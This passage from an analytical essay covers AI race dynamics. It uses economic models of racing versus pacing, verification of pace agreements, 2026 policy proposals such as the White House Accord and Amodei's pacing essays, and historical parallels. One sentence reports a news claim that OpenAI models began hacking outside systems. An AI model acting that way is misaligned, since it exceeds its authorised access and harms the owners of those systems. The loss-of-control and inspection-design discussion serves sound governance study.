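Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, examined when two profit-seeking firms would hold each other back without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 to 1. Safety research, or society's readiness, advances at a constant speed *g*, less than 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, both firms face the same risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit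 at a smaller rate, β.

The firms can race, which means going at full speed whatever happens, or they can pace. A pacing leader that is not too far ahead of safety stops or slows down, and lets both safety and its rival catch up. After that the two firms move forward together at speed *g*. If λ is the risk of disaster per year from racing, the results are:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is stable and the firms cannot keep up a common safe pace.
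- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

If α is 40% a year, β is 20% and *g* is a half, the cutoffs are risks of 10% and 20% a year. The lower cutoff equals the extra profit growth the two firms get by racing together instead of keeping pace with safety. Below it, both firms prefer to race, though Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' profits, not the harm a disaster would do to anyone else. The upper cutoff equals what a firm gains from its own extra speed. Above it, a leader would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

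Between 10% and 20%, both firms prefer the common pace, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced too. That small loss is enough to keep the race going. The firms can escape if each promises to hold the common pace as long as the other does, and threatens to race forever if the other abandons it. This works as long as racing forever is worse for both firms than keeping the common pace.

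Faster progress in safety, greater danger and more patient firms each make pacing easier to sustain. But pacing requires the leader to let its rival catch up. A leader already far ahead of safety may prefer to keep racing, because the wait would be too long.

### When a pause serves a country's own interest

The firms in that model always know who is ahead and what they will earn. Countries racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would know neither. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, asked when pausing would still be in a country's own interest. If two countries make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability

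1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is the front-runner's advantage in capability, σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence, and e is the mathematical constant 2.718. With no advantage, each country has a 50% chance. With Δ = 0.3 and σ = 0.1, the front-runner has a 95% chance.

If the winner's AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. The loser therefore gets nothing when *W* = 1. If the winner loses control of its AI, both countries get −*C*. The safety level, *s*, is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racing winner has a 15% chance of losing control. A country that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^*B*, where *B* = (1 − *s*) ÷ σ. At σ = 0.1, *B* is 1.5 and the odds rise about 4.5-fold.

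A pause in this model is temporary. One of the two countries still ends up with superintelligence, but safely, so the model is a fairly good description of a team that consults people and then continues.

Two equal countries with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1 each get 0.5 if both pause. If one races, its chance of winning goes up to 82%, and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). The table gives each country's payoffs for three values of *C*.

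| Cost of losing control, *C* | Both pause | Races while the rival pauses | Pauses while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

If losing control is as bad as winning is good (*C* = 1), racing is better whatever the rival does. If it is three times as bad, pausing is better as long as the rival pauses too. If it is ten times as bad, pausing is better even if the rival races. The better choice changes at *C* values of about 1.6 and 8.9.

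Roussel and colleagues do not estimate *C*. They argue that governments have grown more afraid of losing control since 2023, citing open letters, opinion polls and the founding of national AI safety institutes. That may be true, but it doesn't show that any government puts *C* above 1.6. Roussel and colleagues derived their 15% figure from surveys in which AI researchers disagreed widely, and a lower figure would make racing more attractive.

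### Hidden progress

Rivals can hold each other to a common pace only if they can see when one of them speeds up. AI companies often have more capable models in-house than the ones they sell. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Two countries could look at the same evidence and disagree about which was ahead.

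Fudenberg and Koh added a fixed lag between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that secretly goes to full speed builds a lead before its rival can respond, and keeps it even if the rival then starts racing. If the danger is below the lower cutoff, the firms still cannot sustain a common pace. If it is above the upper cutoff, they can, whatever the lag. Between the cutoffs, they depend on the threat of a race to sustain a common pace, and the threat works only if the lag is short enough.

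With the profit figures used above, a discount rate of 25% a year and a constant risk whenever the firms are ahead of safety, the formula gives a maximum lag of about eight months if that risk is 11% a year, and four years if it is 15%. These limits are generous for ordinary firms, but if profits, danger, discounting and safety research all moved 100 times as fast, as they might for teams at *k* = 100, the limits would shrink to about two and a half days and two weeks, both too short for monthly inspections.

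An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models a race in which a firm that stops developing can never start again. If the firms can monitor each other perfectly, at least one eventually stops. If what they observe of each other is very noisy, both may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stopped could not count on its rival noticing and stopping in time.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowing more about rivals makes races more dangerous. But the teams in their model choose only once, so they can use that information only to decide how much safety to give up. Firms that can respond to each other can also use it to punish cheating. Accelerated teams would have many chances to respond, so openness would probably help them keep a common pace, unless the leader learned it was too far ahead to need one.

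### How much of the race is about the prize

Even without a rival, a company might hurry because it wants its profits sooner, or because other people would bear part of the danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate these motives. In his model, three equal AI companies pass through a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it is better than human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. Finishing earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

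Gan measures the pressure to race by asking how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a company accepted it. The answer is about 8.3% a month, which he divides as follows:

| Reason for refusing to wait | Calculation | Size, % a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting: profits are worth more if they come sooner | monthly discount rate | 0.25 |
| Shared hazard: each company counts only a third of the danger it adds | 0.25 × 2 rivals | 0.50 |
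| The contest: delay lets rivals win the prize | 7.5 × 2 rivals × ½ (the prize's share of the industry's value) | 7.5 |

If the three companies had to follow a common rule, none of them could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. They would also take the whole danger into account, and would then accept another month of delay to reduce it by only 0.25%. The takeoff would take 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. The extra 51 months would be long enough to hold four citizens' assemblies of average length, one after another.

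These sizes rest on assumptions rather than measurements. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and assumed that racing companies would spend half of their computing power on research. He then set the contest's strength to the level that would explain that choice. The contest's share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule also depends on the order of the calculation. It is 91% if the contest is removed before the shared hazard, and 39% if it is removed after. The average of the two is 65%, but it falls to 44% if full-speed development carries a 25% risk, which makes the shared hazard the larger part.

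Gan also calculated what happens if one company slows down alone. If it cuts its research almost to nothing, as the common rule would require, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring. The race is shorter and riskier with more companies. With two, it takes 28 months and carries a 53% risk, while with four it takes less than 15 months and the risk is 81%.

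He applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so each company has as much to gain from hurrying as before, and the race in the model does not slow down. The audits could still reduce the danger by getting companies to do more safety work. In the model, if all three companies raised safety work from 5% to 25% of their computing power, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. But they would also raise research from 50% to 75%, because the added safety would make it less dangerous to go faster. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

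Gan did not assess how well the audits work, and the model leaves out any trust the companies might build by meeting regularly. But such an agreement would do little to help a company that wanted to pause and consult people, because its rivals could keep working.

### When only one team fears drift

A safer AI protects everyone from an accident, but when a team checks its own values, who benefits depends on what the team could do if those values drifted. If it then gained power over everybody, its rivals would suffer along with its sponsors, so both sides would have a reason to slow down. If the rivals could still defend themselves, only the sponsors would lose. Tan's comparison with nuclear war suggests that this private loss would do more than a shared one to discourage the team from racing, because a private loss doesn't cancel out. But the rivals would have no reason to wait while the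 team consulted. A bitter enemy might not care whether the team's values had drifted, since it would consider defeat by a loyal team no better.

Teams may also disagree about how likely drift is. Roussel and colleagues leave unequal fears to future work, but their formulas can be applied to an example. Suppose two equal teams use the payoffs in the table above, but one puts *C* at 3 and the other at 1. The less worried team races whatever the other does. The worried team would prefer a joint pause, but with its rival racing, it races too, because racing gives it −0.03 and waiting gives it −0.19. It would wait alone only if it put *C* above 8.9, and it would then have an 82% chance of losing.

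A worried team can do better if it is ahead. With Δ = 0.3, it has a 95% chance of winning when both teams race. If it waits while its rival races, it still has an 82% chance, and in this model it prefers to wait. A worried team that is level with its rival, or behind, doesn't have this option.

Even two teams that both fear drift may race if each trusts its own values more than the other's. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium". It equals *D* multiplied by the difference between the probability that the team's own AI is safe and the probability that its rival's is. Suppose a team thinks it has a 90% chance of staying loyal to its values and its rival only 70%, and that a disaster would be five times as bad as winning is good (*D* = 5). The premium is then 5 × 0.2 = 1, which equals the full value of winning. A team that regularly consults people has good reason to think its values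 are more reliable than its rival's, and may therefore decide that stopping to consult is too risky.

Suspicion can have the same effect as real disagreement. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational enough to stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, the firms may either stop at once or race to the end. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which players' unsafe choices depended mainly on what their opponents had done and who was ahead, and less on their general willingness to take risks. A team that did fear drift might therefore stop consulting people once it saw itself falling behind.

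Slowing down is harder to justify when people take a long time to answer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, *g* is the speed at which safety advances. For a team that consults people, it would be the speed at which ordinary people can understand and approve its work. If that is a hundredth of the team's full speed, *g* is 0.01 instead of 0.5, and the two cutoffs in the example above rise from 10% and 20% a year to about 20% and 40%. The teams would have to believe drift was about twice as dangerous before they agreed to keep to a pace people could follow.

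The less worried team only has to wait, though. It doesn't have to share the fear of drift or consult anyone itself, and it might wait because it was afraid of an accident or a war. The worried team could also persuade it to wait by promising it a share of the winnings. If the loser got half as much as the winner (*W* = 0.5), a team that put *C* at 1 would rather pause than race, as long as it trusted the other team to pause too. A team that saw no danger in racing would accept only if the loser got as much as the winner, and one that valued growth for its own sake might refuse even then.

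## Agreements to hold a common pace in practice

Two teams that both want to wait still have to agree on what waiting means. Suppose one team stops all work, while its rival thinks it has promised only to release nothing new. The rival will come out of the pause ahead without breaking its word. An agreement to hold a common pace has to specify what it limits, whom it binds, how the parties would detect a breach, how they would respond to one, and how long each pause lasts.

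### What each part has to do

The agreement has to limit either progress itself or something that progress depends on. A ban on new releases limits neither. A limit on computing power for research slows progress, but less than one might expect. In Gan's model, a company that cuts research's share of its computing power from 50% to 25% takes 22 months instead of 18 to get through the takeoff. Research speed falls by a smaller proportion than the computing power does, and the company keeps installing new computers in the meantime.

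An agreement also changes which kind of pause is best. A team that waits alone wants to keep as much of its work going as it can. If its rival stops too, neither falls behind by stopping completely, and a complete stop is much easier to check than a slowdown. A data centre that has suspended its emulations uses far less electricity, and a meter on the supply line would record the drop.

The agreement only has to bind the teams that could catch up with the signatories during all their planned pauses combined, with some margin for mistakes about how far along each team is. A team that follows the same path at the same speed, but a year behind, can work through three months of the signatories' pauses and still be nine months behind. If the signatories want more time to consult, they have to persuade more teams to join.

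Suppose two teams at the same stage agree to pause and one secretly carries on. If the honest team notices after ten days and needs four more days to restart its own work, the cheat has gained 14 days. Once the honest team resumes work, the gap stops growing but doesn't close. To make cheating pointless, the penalty has to erase that lead, for example by making the cheat stop until the honest team catches up, and somebody has to be strong enough to impose it. Refusing to sell the cheat more chips would hurt it eventually, but it could keep using the chips it already had.

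The pause also has to last long enough for the public to answer. A fixed end date leaves little to argue about, but the public may not have finished by then. If the pause lasts until the public has answered, whoever runs the consultation can prolong it, and rivals will suspect them of doing so. One compromise is a fixed period that a third party can extend.

### Inspectors copied from both sides

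Governments that distrust each other rarely give foreign inspectors free access, because an inspector who can spot a breach can also bring home military secrets. Shulman suggests a way for emulations to avoid this problem. He imagines two countries, each run by copies of a different emulation, that sign a treaty restricting a dangerous technology. Joint teams of copies from both sides carry out the inspections.

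Each team runs inside an open-source program that protects the minds in it from tampering. Its members examine the incoming pictures and data together, which makes it harder for one side to show them a staged scene. They observe and test people in both countries for violations. Every member has a separate way to alert the outside world, so one side's copies can't silence the other's. Everyone can read the messages, which have to be short to leave little room for hidden codes. The program regularly resets the inspectors to a saved state, and they forget what they have seen, so a country can admit them without fearing that the other will use their knowledge to attack it, except as punishment for a violation.

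Short messages limit how much a spy could leak. A team that sends either "all clear" or "breach" once an hour, on a fixed timetable, can send at most 8,760 bits a year, about as much as 180 words of English. That is far too little to smuggle out an emulated engineer. It is enough to give the location of a weapon, but the spy would have to raise a string of false alarms in public to send it.

These inspectors can also think as fast as the people they watch. At *k* = 1,000, a team that reports once a subjective month reports every 44 minutes of ordinary time. Because of the resets, the inspectors never serve long enough for their values to drift, or for the people they watch to win them over.

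But inspectors whose memories are repeatedly reset cannot notice slow changes. A breach that takes ten subjective years to prepare may look innocent in any single month. The inspectors could leave a sealed record for their successors, but it would contain the secrets that the resets are meant to erase, and someone would have to guard it. Both countries also need to know that the running program is the published one and that neither has altered the hardware. And the inspectors can only watch the places they know about. Shulman's answer is to use a great many inspectors. He notes that a large enough version of the scheme would merge the parties into a singleton, so two governments that wanted only a pause might end up creating a world government.

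### What inspectors can check today

For now, nobody can copy an inspector, but outsiders who want to know whether an AI company is keeping to an agreed pace can look at its hardware, training runs and releases.

Hardware is the easiest thing to check. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, and a large data centre needs so much power and cooling that it is hard to hide. Inspectors can visit and count the machines. But a limit on chips restricts how much thinking a team does in total, not how fast any member thinks. If the cost of running an emulation rises in proportion to its speed, as Hanson expects, hardware that runs 1,000 emulations at human speed could run ten at 100 times human speed.

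Counting chips also doesn't show what they are being used for. Gan points out that AI companies do research and serve customers on the same chips. If a company broke a promise to halve its research, its data centres would look just as busy from outside as if it had kept it. With emulations, the inspector would have to distinguish an engineer working for a customer from an identical copy designing the next generation.

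An inspector has to be inside the company to check a training run. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that every leading AI company give outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access that employees have. He calls this the key step for verifying any promise about pace, and compares it to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators could see which model the researchers were using and when the next training run began. They would also learn enough to help a competitor, which matters little when the evaluator is an independent charity but a great deal when the United States and China are inspecting each other. Shulman's resets would solve this problem, but they can't be used on human inspectors, who would remember what they saw.

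Releases are public, so anyone can check them, but they come too late to reveal a hidden sprint. Fast teams would have to catch one within days or weeks. Limits on training runs would also miss much of what emulations do, because a team of emulations can get more done without a training run, by running more copies or running them faster.

Speed makes all of this harder for human inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, normally gives 24 hours' notice of visits under its stricter inspection agreements. That would give a team at *k* = 100 100 days of its own time to prepare, and a team at *k* = 1,000 nearly three years. During an eight-hour inspection, the team at *k* = 100 would have another month to think about its answers. Inspectors following everything one member of that team did, at normal human speed,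 would need about 420 people working 40-hour weeks.

Random sampling would reduce the work, as would AI systems that read the records, although someone would have to check those systems. Slow inspectors are best at checking things that change slowly. Nobody can build a data centre overnight, however fast its designers think, and a person can tell as well as a machine can that a computer is switched off. An agreement to stop completely is therefore more realistic for fast teams under slow inspectors than an agreement to go at half speed.

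### Proposals and promises in 2026

AI companies and governments discussed a common pace throughout the second half of 2026, and a few of them took small steps towards one. They were worried about accidents and loss of control, and consultation was at most a secondary aim.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress until nobody could understand or control the results. They also said that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world had no tools for slowing everyone at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among those who signed.

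Amodei went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes three steps: embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to accept regardless of what its competitors did; common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries; and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He hoped to gain an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability. Most of that time would go into safety research, but he also wanted more time for public deliberation, because "society must have a say in how this technology is used."

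Within a day, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed that AI development should slow down. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, explains that this agreement was not enough because the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. Both were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and AI stocks fell after the calls for restraint.

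On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its terms. Each company that trains or deploys frontier models should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and a separate internal team to make sure those controls work. It should also have an independent outside auditor and a committee of independent board members who receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The companies will meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though it allows that these measures could become law. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

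Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, the outside auditor may be the accord's most important control.

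In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made a more specific proposal, a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block training or releases that put the public at unacceptable risk. A company that trained a much more capable model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei still opposed a general pause because he thought it infeasible and feared that authoritarian states would get ahead.

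The waiting period is the closest thing to a consultation period in the 2026 proposals. It comes just before a decision that may be hard to reverse, it recurs with every major model, and other work continues in the meantime. An average citizens' jury would fit within 60 days if the organisers recruited its members beforehand. The proposal doesn't require companies to consult anyone during the wait, but adding that requirement would be a small step.

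Forecasters expected the rule to slow progress by a few months. Gould and Bostock calculated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, much less than the extra year or two Amodei had wanted. Lifland reported a similar result from his group's model. If the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The same wait would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

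Anthropic's own 14-day wait and its delay in pretraining were even smaller steps. Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 50 km/h instead of 90, but now thought 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. Investors seemed untroubled, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

The two leading countries agreed on much less. At the India AI Impact Summit in February, the leader of the American delegation argued for rejecting global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with headquarters in China. The United States did not sign, according to the Washington Examiner's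 *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). But when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said afterwards that they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

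A hotline could help each country find out whether a strange event was an accident or an attack, but not how fast the other was going. The table compares the year's more specific measures with Shulman's treaty.

| | What it limits | Whom it binds | Who checks | What follows a breach | Length of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Nothing that affects speed | Six companies | Internal and outside auditors | No legal penalty | None |
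| Anthropic's own waiting period | Use of a new model to improve later ones | Anthropic | Embedded evaluators | No legal penalty | 14 days per model |
| Amodei's proposed law | Use of a much stronger model to improve later ones | Leading companies in the United States | Testers and embedded evaluators | Government could block dangerous training or releases | 60–90 days per model, or longer if an agency decides |
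| Shulman's treaty | Development of a dangerous technology | Two or more countries | Joint teams of copies | Public alarm, then punishment | As long as the treaty lasts |

### Objections from rivals, lawyers and outsiders

Critics have long accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, which means getting the government to write rules that favour the leading companies. Sacks made the same charge against the November plan, according to the Axios report *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Smaller companies have some reason for suspicion, because in August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other leading companies to settle a voluntary framework for frontier models, and then kept the rules private. Nolan (2026) covered the smaller companies' complaints in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

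The details of Amodei's proposal count against the charge. A company that wanted protection would probably ask for a single federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei opposing both. Under his proposal, states could go further in most areas, and a company that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm it carelessly caused.

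Critics rightly object that if everyone slows down equally, whoever is ahead stays ahead, and better drafting won't change that. This appeals to a leader that wants to consult people, but those behind it dislike the arrangement and may want something in return, such as a share of the profits or a chance to catch up first.

The Chinese government was suspicious too, and dismissed the September calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, and he wanted the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China while it negotiated. A Chinese official could easily read this as a request to slow down alongside a competitor that was still trying to hold China back. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it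 there, because "whoever wins AI, wins."

Amodei's answer to Trump, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland doubts this because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so China would have to slow down as well. He would have the United States pause AI research first, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume, but no faster than it had to. Amodei's view may be good enough for a team that needs only a few weeks at a time, but a team that wants to consult people throughout a long transition would find it hard to avoid Lifland's conclusion that China must slow down too.

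Before his visit to Washington, Xi expressed interest in a joint effort on AI governance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers*. China's complaint was about the American companies' motives and did not rule out an agreement between governments.

American companies that agreed to slow down might also break antitrust law, which exists to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful kinds of coordination would need government support. Gan notes that lawyers have raised this concern about the accord's regular meetings, although the companies promised only to discuss safety. The Justice Department judges qualifying joint research and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition rather than forbidding them outright. Gan thinks his model supports treating an agreement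 on research pace differently from one on prices or output, but says it doesn't prove an exemption would be harmless. A law that imposed the pace on every company would avoid the problem, since the companies would not have to agree on anything.

Every agreement leaves someone out. Thinking Machines, whose chief scientist signed the July statement, did not sign the accord, and neither did any Chinese company. A team that wants to consult can ignore outsiders who are far enough behind, but they may catch up, because a pause gives researchers who dislike waiting a reason to move to a company outside the agreement. Governments can constrain companies within their borders by law and some others through the supply of chips, but controlling the supply works less well against a country that makes more of its own chips.

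Open-weight models make outsiders stronger because anyone with enough hardware can run the published weights and build on them, and nobody can take them back. If the best open-weight model is six months behind the leader, every competent outsider with the hardware is at most about six months behind in software. That limits how long the leader can pause unless the developers of open-weight models pause too. An agreement would therefore have to cover publication as well as research.

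Gan reaches the opposite conclusion about a world in which everyone publishes everything immediately. In his model, no company could then get ahead by hurrying, and each would bear all the danger its own research added. The companies would therefore slow to the same pace as under a common rule, without any inspectors. But real companies publish late and hold back their best work, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. An accelerated team that published once a month would still be more than eight years ahead of its readers in subjective time at *k* = 100.

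### How long earlier agreements lasted

Business cartels are a useful comparison because their members also promise to hold back, profit if everyone does, and gain by cheating. Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed the economic research on them in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006). Across a range of studies, cartels lasted about five years on average, though many broke up within a year and others lasted for decades. Cheating destroyed some, but the bigger problems were new competitors and changes in the market that forced the members to renegotiate.

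Five years would be enough for many consultations, but new competitors and new technology would presumably arrive much faster in a world of accelerated teams. If everything that breaks up a cartel happened 100 times as fast, a cartel that would have lasted five years would last 18 days. Ordinary people would still need a weekend for a deliberative poll and five weeks for a citizens' jury. A treaty or a law might last longer than a cartel, because most cartels are illegal and their members can't ask a court to enforce the deal. Economists also mostly study discovered cartels, which may not be typical.

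Scientists have kept at least one agreement to pause. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined genes from different organisms, until they had a better idea of the dangers. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could resume. The American government issued formal guidelines the following year.

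The pause before the Asilomar meeting was narrow and lasted about seven months, and everyone knew the meeting would follow. A team that wants to consult others before going ahead would ask for something similar, though the people at Asilomar consulted mainly each other. Biologists also had little reason to cheat, because they gained from an experiment by publishing it, and publishing a forbidden one would have exposed the breach. By contrast, a company or an army that secretly builds a better AI can benefit from it without telling anyone how it was built.

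The Soviet Union secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which it signed in 1972 and which took effect in 1975. The treaty bans developing and stockpiling germ weapons but does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. After signing, Soviet leaders expanded their weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on bad meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, because a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. Data centres present a similar problem, since one that serves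 customers looks much like one that does research.

Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later moved to the United States, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were also violating the Biological Weapons Convention. The best evidence of the Soviet breach came from another insider, Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989. Russia admitted the breach in 1992, 17 years after the treaty came into force. A team staffed by copies of a few loyal emulations might never produce a defector, so its rivals would have to rely much more on inspection.

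## Whether a short transition ends the race

An agreement to wait only has to last until speed no longer determines who holds power. If that takes a year or two, a team might not need an agreement. There would be too little time for a rival that started a year behind to catch up, or for a slightly more productive lineage to crowd out the others. The team could consult people throughout the transition and still be safe at the end, though somewhat smaller than it might have been.

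### How long the transition might last

Hanson gets his estimate of a year or two by extending a historical pattern. In a talk about *The Age of Em*, he said that the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years while people lived by foraging, every 1,000 years once they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Each shift to a faster pace took less time than one doubling at the previous pace. If the pattern continues, the economy will start to double about once a month sometime in the next century or so. Hanson also considers how long today's factories would need to reproduce their own mass, which likewise suggests a doubling every few weeks. He told MIT IDE, a research group that studies the digital economy, that after a year or two something else may happen, "I know not what."

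In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon gives other reasons to expect the stage to be brief. If human researchers can design an AI as capable as themselves, emulated researchers can do it sooner, so the research will lead to such an AI unless somebody stops it for good. Emulated people can also experiment on their own brains and on ways of educating new copies, then run the best version on every available computer at once. And one lineage might take over most of the hardware, by outcompeting the others or by hacking, and use it to invent something more powerful.

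Salamon names four outcomes that would be stable: totalitarianism, human extinction, a controlled intelligence explosion and an uncontrolled one. If she is right, the window will probably be short, but that is little comfort to a team that wants to consult people. If the race ends when somebody builds a much more capable AI, whoever builds it first may determine everything that follows. Suppose two equal teams are each a year of work away from building it, and one of them waits for a day after every ten days of work. That team will finish more than five weeks after the other, and will have lost before selection has had time to work.

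A short window therefore helps a cautious team only if it closes for some other reason, such as better defences or an end to rapid growth. The benefit then depends on how far the team has fallen behind by the time the window closes.

### Counting doublings instead of years

Hanson expects the age of emulations to be brief because he expects growth to be fast. A better measure of its length is the number of times the competing groups double in size before it ends. The table combines the growth rates from Hanson's talk with the rough lengths for each era from his blog post *A Post-Em-Era Hint*.

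| Era | Length | Doubling time | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2 million years | 250,000 years | 8 |
| Farming | 7,000–10,000 years | 1,000 years | 7–10 |
| Industry so far | 160–240 years | 15 years | 11–16 |
| Emulations (forecast) | 1–2 years | 1 month | 12–24 |

By this measure, the age of emulations would be at least as long as the farming era, and farmers had time to displace foragers across most of the world.

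Suppose two groups start out equal. One doubles in size every *d* months. The other is just as productive but stops to consult people for one day in every eleven, so its doubling time is 10% longer. When the window closes after *T* months, the first group is larger by a factor of

2^(*T*/*d* − *T*/1.1*d*)

The table gives the results for a two-year window.

| Rival's doubling time | Doublings in two years | Rival's size compared with the cautious group | Cautious group's share of the total |
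|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 1.13 times | 47% |
| 3 months | 8 | 1.7 times | 38% |
| 1 month | 24 | 4.5 times | 18% |
| 2 weeks | 52 | 27 times | 4% |

The cautious group loses very little if doublings are yearly. If they are monthly, it ends up like a medium-sized country next to a large one, and if they are fortnightly, it is a minor power.

Under the formula, the cautious group's relative size halves each time its waiting adds up to another of its rival's doubling times. If both groups double monthly while working, a leader with a six-month head start begins 64 times as large as its follower. After waiting three months in total, it is still eight times as large.

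If a team with a six-month lead spends a tenth of its time waiting, it loses about two and a half months over two years, so it stays ahead. Over ten years it loses a full year, which is more than its lead. The argument from a short transition is therefore sound for a team that is already ahead and consults at a modest, steady rate. Whether it holds for a team with equal rivals depends on how fast those rivals grow.

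Lineages of accelerated minds may grow faster than the economy, because a lineage that rents its computers can take over existing machines, and copying software takes very little time. If hardware is for sale to the highest bidder, a more productive lineage could double its numbers several times while the economy doubled once, and selection might finish long before the transition ended. A group that owned its computers and refused to sell them would lose share only as fast as its rivals could build new ones.

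### Drift in a short window

A short window does not prevent value drift either, because accelerated minds would experience it as a long time. In the interview with MIT IDE, Hanson puts an emulation's useful career at perhaps a subjective century. At *k* = 1,000, a two-year window would last 2,000 subjective years, enough for about twenty successive careers. Over those generations, the team could change as much without rivals as with them, even before allowing for selection among its own departments.

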